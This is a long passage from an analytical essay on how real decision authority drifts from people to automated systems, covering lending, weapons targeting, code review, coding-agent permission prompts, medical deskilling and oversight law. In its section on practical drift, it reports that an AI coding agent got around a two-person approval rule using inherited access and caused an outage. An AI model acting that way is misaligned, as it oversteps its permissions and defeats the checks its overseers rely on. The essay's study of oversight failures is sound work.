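The directive does not define "appropriate". In a paper for UN talks in 2018, American officials wrote that the appropriate level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that it need not involve manual control of the weapon. This flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew under missile attack may have to let a defensive gun fire by itself, and requiring a minute's thought before each shot would make the gun too slow to stop the missiles. It also means that the directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a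 target and does not list what the reviewer must see.

It also treats automating the early steps of the kill chain as compatible with human control. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous even if software finds, tracks and prioritises potential targets and brings them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The same standard would count the second bank's loan officer as in control of lending.

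Lavender and Maven are not weapons. They propose targets to people who then use ordinary bombs and missiles, so rules on weapon design apply to them only indirectly, if at all. The law of war still obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking. But according to the Intercept report that Bot Mutiny summarises, the autonomous weapons treaty that governments discussed at the UN in November 2026 would exclude target identification systems such as Maven, because the UN definition covers only single systems that both select a target and strike it.

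## Drift without a decision to delegate

Drift occurs when real authority moves to an automated system while formal authority stays where it was, and nobody entitled to delegate has decided on the transfer as a whole. If formal authority also moves, as when a bank amends its rules to let software approve small loans, anyone who reads the rules can see the change.

The word "total" matters because people nearly always approve the parts, as they did at the second bank.

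A company's written policy cannot show whether real authority has moved. For AI agents that need a person's approval before they act, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends looking at evidence of what reviewers do, such as how long they take and how often they edit or reject proposals.

### Three tests

Once that evidence shows that control has moved, three tests separate delegation from drift:

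1. Did anyone entitled to delegate approve this transfer?
2. Did they know its cumulative size?
3. Could they have refused it?

Delegation requires a yes to all three questions from the same person or body. If a risk manager approves a change without knowing the total, and an auditor knows the total but cannot approve anything, they have not jointly decided to delegate. Knowing the total does not require knowing every case. A manager who introduces a filter after learning that it will reject 30% of applicants knows enough. Refusal must also be a practical option, so a manager who "approves" automatic lending after the last underwriter has left is only acknowledging what has already happened.

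Drift becomes delegation once an executive learns how much has been automated in total and leaves it in place despite being able to reverse it.

The answers depend on whose authority is in question, so one case can be delegation at one level and drift at another.

| Case | Approved? | Total known? | Refusal possible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers describe it | Yes, by commanders | Yes at first, less clearly later | Yes | Mostly delegation |
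| Referral band cut from 15% to 5% at once | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delegation |
| The same cut in ten small steps | Each step only | No | Yes | Drift |
| Moderation queue that outgrows its staff | No | Perhaps | Yes, by hiring | Drift until someone in charge accepts it |
| Credit score used as a cut-off | By each lender, for its own loans | By each lender, for its own loans | Yes | Delegation by the lender, drift across the market |
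| Programmer who switches on automatic approval | By the programmer, perhaps not by the employer | Not always | Yes | Delegation by the programmer, possibly drift for the employer |

On the officers' account, Lavender passes all three tests at first, but the second answer becomes doubtful after the army lowered the cut-off score.

The lender's board may never review a large reduction in the referral band if it is made in small steps. If each of ten adjustments narrows the band by a tenth, it shrinks from 15% of applications to about 5.2%. An analyst can defend each adjustment as minor, so a rule that sends only "major" changes to the board would send none of them.

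With the moderation queue, nobody adjusts anything. Users post more, and the share of flagged posts that people review falls by itself.

A lender that refuses everyone below a certain credit score is deciding only about its own loans. But if most lenders rely on the same agency's score, a person with a low one may be unable to borrow from any of them. No single lender chose that outcome or had the right to choose it for the others. Legislators could have decided whether one company's calculation should have that much influence, but a market can give it that influence without their ever considering the question.

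A programmer uses a coding agent that prompts for approval before it runs a command, and turns the prompts off. This is about as clear a decision to delegate as anyone makes in these cases. But the programmer can delegate only what they have the authority to delegate, and the people who wrote their employer's security rules may have assumed that a person looks at each command.

### How small changes accumulate

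At the second bank, drift could proceed like this:

1. Applications double, and the number of loan officers stays the same.
2. To clear the backlog, a risk manager raises the cut-off for automatic refusals slightly, and does so again the next quarter.
3. During a busy December, officers get permission to skip the bank statements for small loans. Nobody withdraws it in January.
4. Officers who have accepted hundreds of correct proposals look less closely at the next one.
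5. Experienced officers get out of practice at judging a loan without the score, and new ones never learn.
6. The vendor trains its next model on the loans that came out of this process.

The steps can come in a different order, and a bank can have some without the others. Much of the evidence from tracking the same people over time is about programming, because coding tools log who approved what.

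### More work for the same reviewers

Programmers propose a change to shared code in a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer.

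By the tenth month, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |
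| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed therefore rose from 11 to about 99, while the number that got a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a smaller share of the code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

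He and colleagues found no sign that the code suddenly got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written code. Compared with other changes by the same programmer in the same month, it drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

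The three tests give a mixed result. The CTO openly chose to double output, and late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval, which somebody must have authorised. That looks like delegation. The decline in human review looks more like drift, because the company judged success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose whether or not anybody had read them. If the CTO knew how much code was going in without a human reader, that part was delegation too, but the paper by He and colleagues does not report whether he or she knew.

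### Why each step looks small

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how a series of acceptable steps can move a limit. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage. Engineers and managers analysed it, judged it tolerable and flew again, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and argued that it happened mostly without anyone knowingly breaking the rules.

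A lender does something similar if it compares this quarter's referral band only with last quarter's. Each comparison shows a cut of a tenth, but a comparison with the original band would show that two thirds of the human decisions were gone. The lender may be in a worse position than NASA was, because NASA's engineers could see scorched seals, while a narrower referral band leaves no visible damage.

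Scott Snook studied a 1994 accident in which American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. He described a related process called *practical drift*, in which units adapt general procedures to their own work and local practice slowly moves away from the written rules. The adaptations are usually sensible and do no harm while the units work separately. They become dangerous when one unit has to depend on another, because each assumes that everyone else still follows the procedure as written.

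Programmers who use coding agents have many chances to adapt a rule in this way. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before each action, but users can write rules that let some commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow anything that runs in a programming language such as Python. A Python program can do almost anything the user can, so a rule that looks narrow removes the check in practice. A programmer who writes one chose to hand over some control, but may not know how much. A security team that still counts on a person approving each command is making the assumption that Snook warned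 about.

An exception made for a person can also pass to a program. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents with AI systems. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was working on a bug fix with high-level access that it had inherited from an engineer. It got around a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. Whoever granted the engineer that access had probably not decided that an agent should have it. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends heavily on the agent's configuration, not only on its underlying model. Their collection also includes incidents in which supervision lapsed while the system was still working as expected. Incident databases contain only what people report, so they cannot show how common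 such incidents are.

### Habituation or justified trust

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents on public software projects. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9% to 42.4%.

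Reviewers also wrote less. From the first tenth to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in comments fell by 28%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects went down over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less approving.

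Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation. They argue that reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents would approve more often but still inspect the code just as deeply. This is the weakest part of their case, because in Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal with a very reliable subordinate has good reason to check less. A reviewer who finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, however carefully they read. Developers updated the agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved. Their results show that reviewers left more to the agents, but not whether the reviewers were wrong to do so.

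An experiment that Anthropic commissioned comes closer to an answer, because the correct response was known. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission request so that it showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

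Approving a plainly dangerous command is hard to describe as justified trust in that command. But the decline from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. If that result holds in ordinary use, handing over this particular decision makes people safer, whether they do it deliberately or by drift.

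In ordinary use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people were inattentive. The contrast suggests that many users focus on the decisions they think matter. This is sensible unless an important command appears among the routine ones.

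### From approving to interrupting

People can stop approving each step an agent takes without giving up control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

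Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and *SWE-chat* (2026) also suggests that real users stay involved. They interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts, even when they left all the code-writing to it.

More interruptions do not show that control stayed the same. Someone who has switched off permission requests can no longer object by refusing one, so some interruptions replace refusals. In Anthropic's sample, only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, their interruptions supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool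 enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

Anthropic made the automated check the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It did so openly, announcing the change, notifying users and letting them switch back. It is less clear whether each user has delegated anything, because a person who dismisses the notice unread has accepted the default without knowing what it covers.

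### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also argued that automation takes over the routine work on which operators used to practise and leaves them the unusual situations that require the most skill. Someone who rarely runs a process by hand may therefore have to take over when it goes wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that long use weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, and studies that measure the same experts with and without AI over time are much rarer.

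The best-known such study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths. The software was in use only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

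That is a large drop in so short a time for such experienced doctors, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The centres performed nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Examinations *with* the software in that period found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the earlier unaided rate. Lost skill alone cannot easily explain that, unless the doctors had become less attentive even with the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they call for randomised studies before anyone generalises from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling and lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation for the decline.

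A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% before the software to 27.2% after it was removed for experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% for less experienced ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

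The two results may not conflict. Small growths are easier to miss, and the Norwegian measure left out those under 5 mm. In Poland, the average number of *advanced* adenomas per examination did not change. Doctors could have become slightly worse at spotting small growths while remaining just as good at finding the more dangerous ones. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss, since its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with odds of detection up to 24% lower. On this evidence, skill loss from using AI is a reasonable worry, but nobody has yet established that it happens in colonoscopy, and neither study provides much evidence about doctors who have relied on software for ten years.

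If skills do fade, the third test becomes harder to pass. A hospital could switch off the software tomorrow if its doctors were still as good without it, but a bank whose last underwriters left five years ago could not go back to human lending within a week.

### Building on earlier output

Refusal also becomes harder as people build on what the software has produced. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Later changes depend on earlier ones, so a programmer may be extending code that no colleague ever read. To restore full human review, the company would need more reviewers, who would first have to learn what the existing code does.

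Training can add to the problem. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models on human feedback, and warn that poor oversight can then reinforce itself. If people approve an agent's actions without reviewing them, and a developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, the next model learns to produce more of whatever people failed to check. How often this happens is unknown.

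People who delegate openly can keep control if someone still makes the important decisions. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform built by an operator with no formal training in software engineering. Coding agents wrote the software, and other agents did much of the technical review. The operator approved the plan for each feature, tried changes on a private test site, and decided what went live. The coding agents had no access to real patient data. The operator chose this arrangement, understood how much it handed over, and could refuse any change.

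Even so, the operator's knowledge had gaps. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks had returned nothing and the other 90 had passed, it would have shown 100%. During such a gap, the operator relies on more unchecked software than they know, and the second test fails even though nobody has changed the arrangement. Ferris and Bonilla studied one platform and one operator, and they do not claim that it was secure.

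### Does "nobody decided" excuse the managers?

Calling something drift can sound like an excuse, because people set staffing levels and cut-offs. An executive who freezes hiring while the number of flagged posts doubles can foresee that moderators will review half the share they used to. A CTO who asks for twice as much code can foresee that somebody will have to read it. On this view, managers made the decisions that moved control to software, and saying "nobody decided" hides those decisions.

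The usual explanation is that each manager was responsible for one step, with nobody responsible for the combined effect. Suppose a bank's loan officers once read all 1,000 applications it received each month. One manager tightens the filter, so only 800 reach the officers. Another shortens the time limit, and a fifth of those lapse, leaving 640. A third lets software settle a fifth of the rest, leaving 512. A fourth cuts the time per case, so officers can properly read only about 410 of those. Each manager saw only a 20% cut, which would not have alarmed a board, but together the four cuts removed 59% of the human judgement.

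The reply is often right as a description. It fails for the moderation queue, though, if one executive controls the budget and sees the numbers, because that person can see the combined effect. It also doesn't excuse the four bank managers from answering for their own parts, including effects they could have foreseen. And it raises the question of who should have tracked the combined effect. The bank employs people to oversee lending as a whole, and they could have counted how many files officers read. He and colleagues got their figures from the software company's own records, which its managers could have consulted at any time. Failing to look at such figures is neglect, and people can be at fault for neglect without having decided anything.

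If managers could defend themselves by saying they didn't know how much control had been lost in total, they would have a reason not to find out. A finding that control drifted should therefore describe how it moved and leave open who is to blame. Vaughan's account of *Challenger* is compatible with holding managers responsible, since those who sincerely followed their organisation's rules could still have had a duty to ask how far those rules had shifted.

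Treating every case as one manager's hidden decision also has drawbacks. The bank could dismiss the manager who shortened the time limit, but the other three cuts would remain, and still nobody would be considering their combined effect. Blaming the loan officer would be even less fair, because the officer's name is on the refusal but the officer set none of the four limits.

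## Meaningful human control in law and design

The loan officer at the second bank lacks *meaningful human control*. A person has such control when they have the information, time, skill and power to change the outcome, and can answer for it. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had worked out in detail what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it, which they meant to apply beyond weapons.

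### Tracking and tracing

The first condition, *tracking*, requires a system, including the people who work in it, to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this from a theory of moral responsibility in which a phobia can excuse someone, because the person would behave the same way even with a strong reason not to. Tracking therefore depends on what the system would do in other cases. One of their examples is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without fail, but only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

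The second bank's model may have a similar fault. The bank could test this by keeping the plumber's takings the same and changing only how the customers paid, from cash to bank transfer. If the proposal changes from "decline" to "approve", the model is tracking the method of payment instead of the ability to repay.

The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do, including its possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets the condition, although everyone means well. At the bank, the officer who signs the refusal does not know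 where cash deposits go, although the vendor's programmer does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A bank could have meaningful control over an automatic filter if the risk manager understood whom it rejects, changed it when it rejected the wrong people, and answered for the results. An officer can approve every case without meaningful control if the job is only to press a button when a light comes on.

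The account doesn't specify whose reasons count. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, as would a lender whose model faithfully carried out a wish to avoid lending to the self-employed. Control in this sense makes someone responsible for the outcome, whether or not the outcome is good. The conditions also need translating for each use. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio began doing this in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* for cars that switch between human and automated driving.

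### What a reviewer needs

If a bank relies on a reviewer to supply the control, that person needs five things:

- *Information:* the evidence behind the proposal, and a way to find out what the tool left out.
- *Time:* enough to examine that evidence before the decision takes effect.
- *Skill:* the ability to judge the case without the tool, and knowledge of where the tool goes wrong.
- *Power to refuse:* the right to reject the proposal, at a cost low enough that people use it.
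- *Answerability:* a duty to give reasons for the decision, covering what the reviewer was able to control.

Suppose a bank officer has everything needed for meaningful control over a tool's proposals except time. A careful reading takes 12 minutes, so the officer can read 40 files in an eight-hour day, but the bank assigns 120. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, six of the 120 proposals are wrong. If the officer reads 40 files at random and accepts the other 80 proposals, the officer will see two of those errors on average. The officer therefore has meaningful control over 40 cases and almost none over the other 80. Better training would help the officer choose which 40 to read, but the bank should still count the other 80 as automated.

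Another officer has unlimited time, full files and complete freedom to disagree, but cannot review the 300 applications in every 1,000 that a filter rejects before they reach the officer. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed and the filter removes 90 of them, the officer sees ten self-employed people among 700 and may conclude that few applied. Only whoever set and monitors the filter can answer for the 300 rejections, because the officer decided only the other 700 applications.

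### What four laws count as enough

Legislators have tried to define sufficient human involvement in several ways. The table compares the EU's AI Act, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the rules of California's privacy regulator, and New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools.

| Law | What takes a tool or decision outside the main duties | Duties the firm then avoids | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
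| EU AI Act | The tool does not materially influence the outcome | Those for high-risk systems, including human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Act | A person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Special safeguards, such as a right to human intervention | February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | A person who can interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Notice, explanation and, in some cases, an opt-out | January 2027 |
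| New York City law | The tool's output is neither the sole nor the weightiest factor, and does not overrule the others | A yearly bias audit and notice to applicants | July 2023 |

The EU has the most detailed provision on the human reviewer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can waive this for police and border work.

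Article 14 covers information, skill and the power to refuse, but it doesn't mention time. Article 26 says organisations that use such a system must ensure their overseers have competence, training, authority and support, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains. "Support" could include a manageable caseload, but a regulator or court would have to interpret it that way.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means in law to require awareness of a bias. They conclude that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. This criticism fits the earlier evidence on deference, since being aware of the bias does not give an officer more time or less paperwork.

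These duties do not yet bind lenders or recruiters, so nobody can say how well companies comply with Article 14. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

### How a firm can leave a law's scope

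Most of these laws apply only above a threshold, and a firm can often stay below it by describing a person as the decision-maker. California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a firm uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but the regulator dropped that wording. An employer can now treat a scoring tool as outside the rules by training its recruiters to interpret the score, instructing them to look at the CV too, and giving them authority to depart from the score.

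If the recruiters really do this, the exemption is justified. California's definition is good because it requires an actual review as well as the right to conduct one. But it sets no minimum review time, and an outsider who sees only the employer's written procedure cannot tell whether a recruiter weighs the CV or only glances at it. The same tool may still fall under separate California employment rules, in force since October 2025, which also cover systems that *facilitate* a human decision.

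The UK Act has a vaguer test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The Act generally permits automated decisions with safeguards, with tighter restrictions for sensitive data, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law prohibits them with exceptions. A company that wrongly calls its review meaningful therefore withholds the safeguards that would have let an applicant challenge the decision.

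New York City's test depends on weights, which employers can easily adjust. Suppose an employer rates applicants out of 10 on a software score, a CV and a cover letter, weighted 30%, 35% and 35%. Recruiters give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8 for the CV and letter, so each usually changes the total by at most 0.35 points. The software score ranges from 0 to 10, so it can change the total by up to 3 points. The software almost entirely determines the ranking, but it arguably falls outside the law because its score has the lowest weight.

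Research suggests that few employers consider themselves covered by the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers' websites, where they found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is in scope and publishes nothing if it decides that it isn't, so a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer is breaking the law. The paper's title refers to this ambiguity. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

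The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. Linked components would also be assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a supplier could not call a payment categoriser "preparatory" when its results feed a credit score. The exemption from the high-risk category, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, covers narrow procedural or preparatory tasks and never applies to a system that profiles people.

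This is the best treatment of pipelines in any of the four regimes, though the guidelines were still a draft when the European Commission invited comments until 23 July 2026. They also apply only to AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the second bank's fixed minimum-income rule could fall outside the Act if it operates separately from the scoring model.

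The law needs some threshold, because without one it would require audits of even simple tools, such as a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by surname. But legislators could require firms to prove that they fall below it. An employer that claims its recruiters make the decisions would have to record how long they spent, which documents they opened and how often they corrected the tool, and a regulator could ask to see those records.

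### Do oversight rules legitimise bad tools?

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. In 2022, the public policy scholar Ben Green argued that such rules can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The first is that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. The second is that, because the policies assume they can, an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial tool and point to the overseer as the reason it is safe. In a Financial Times article noted by the Ford School (2025), Green also pointed out that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

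Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the tool. Green does not propose removing people from the decision.

Field evidence counts against the first part of the argument as a general claim. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers used other information they had about the family. A minority of the bail judges described earlier also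 improved on their algorithm.

People can sometimes correct a tool's mistakes, and a rule that removed them everywhere would lose those corrections. But an agency cannot know in advance whether its staff will resemble the Allegheny workers or the majority of the judges. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is therefore still reasonable, and a trial of a few months could often provide that evidence. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on whether agencies would have rejected those tools if they could not promise human review. Some might have bought them anyway and had nobody check the results.

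### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When such a system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought the reactor contained too much water. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and had encouraged shortcuts in testing valves. A presidential commission described these wider problems but also wrote that the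 accident would have been minor "except for human failures", and newspapers reported operator error.

The second bank's loan officer is in a similar position, since nobody's name is on the table that put cash deposits under "other".

The nearest person is sometimes at fault, and Elish accepts that the operators' actions worsened the accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver deserved some blame, but Elish's point is about how much of it went to the person with the least say over the car's design.

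Personal responsibility can make people careful if they have the means to act on it. Without those means, it may make them less careful. The earlier figures on blame showed that an officer who fears punishment for a mistaken override may accept a proposal that is probably wrong. A law that makes reviewers answerable without giving them time, information or power to refuse therefore creates crumple zones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend tracing to prevent this. It requires more than a name on a form, because they want people along the chain who can and will act before something goes wrong.

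### Design measures and their evidence

An organisation can change the reviewer's working conditions without waiting for a law. Researchers have tested some of the measures below much more thoroughly than others, and some of the best evidence comes from medicine and from inspection work unrelated to AI.

*Judgement before advice.* A reviewer can record a provisional decision before seeing the tool's proposal. In an online experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs like this, which force people to think, reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the approach with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a judgement first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when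 they disagreed with it. The approach therefore protects reviewers' independence but can also lead them to reject correct advice. It suits reviewers who have information the tool lacks, and it takes extra time. Neither study measured its effect in routine work.

*Planted errors.* Airports and laboratories already plant known cases, as described earlier. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did the same in a hospital, adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, but only 12% when they read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a reviewer who does well in a training exercise full of errors may do much worse in daily work with a tool that is right 99% of the time. Planting errors measures this decline in the field. It may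 also reduce the decline by making errors more common, but that benefit is less well established.

A bank can have a second person review a few randomly chosen cases from scratch and compare the results. In Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested a related reform with private auditors who measured factory pollution. Some auditors were assigned to factories at random, were paid from a central fund instead of by the factory, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. This was a randomised field trial, but it tested several changes together. The auditors had also been dishonest, whereas a loan officer may only be rushed.

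Sampling rejected cases is the only measure here that covers the applications a filter removes. In an American price-fixing case over chicken, a 2018 court order let companies use software to set aside documents as irrelevant, on condition that an expert check a random 2,000 of them. The expert reviewed these mixed with other documents, without knowing which group each came from. An employer could similarly add a few rejected applicants to every shortlist without marking them. If managers often picked one, the filter would be removing people they wanted.

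*Caps on caseload.* American law has limited the workload of people who screen cervical smears since the late 1980s, after press reports that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. A supervisor sets each screener's own limit, which may be lower, and reassesses it every six months. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners passed as negative. When laboratories introduced software that selects the parts of a slide to examine, screeners worked faster and it became tempting to give them more slides. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using such software examined more than 100 slides a day. The study covered only a few screeners, but in real laboratory work. The cap shows that a legislature can directly regulate the time people have for each case,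 which none of the four laws above does.

No published field trial appears to isolate the effect of letting people override without penalty. The studies of judges suggest that blame affects whether people override. In Allegheny, workers corrected errors even when they needed a supervisor's agreement, so a modest obstacle does not always stop people who have good information.

A power delegated to software could lapse after a year unless someone entitled to delegate it renews it. This would address drift by forcing that person to consider how much has been delegated in total. Experience elsewhere is discouraging if renewal requires only a signature. A national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in 1979 lapses unless the president renews it each year, and presidents have renewed it more than 40 times. The person renewing a power is more likely to think about it if the form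 must include recent figures, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and the results of the last sample of rejected cases. Nobody seems to have tested this for automated decisions.

### When more approvals mean less scrutiny

Requiring human approval more often can strengthen control, but beyond some point it weakens it. Suppose a programmer can spend an hour a day on an AI agent's requests and needs a minute to recognise a dangerous one. If the programmer divides the hour evenly, 20 requests get three minutes each, but 600 get six seconds each, which is too little to recognise any of the dangerous ones. In this simple case, the check fails once there are more than 60 requests a day.

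Hospitals have seen this with electronic reminders. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional one in the same patient visit. The clinicians may have been right to ignore many of the reminders, but a clinician who dismisses them by habit will also dismiss the important ones.

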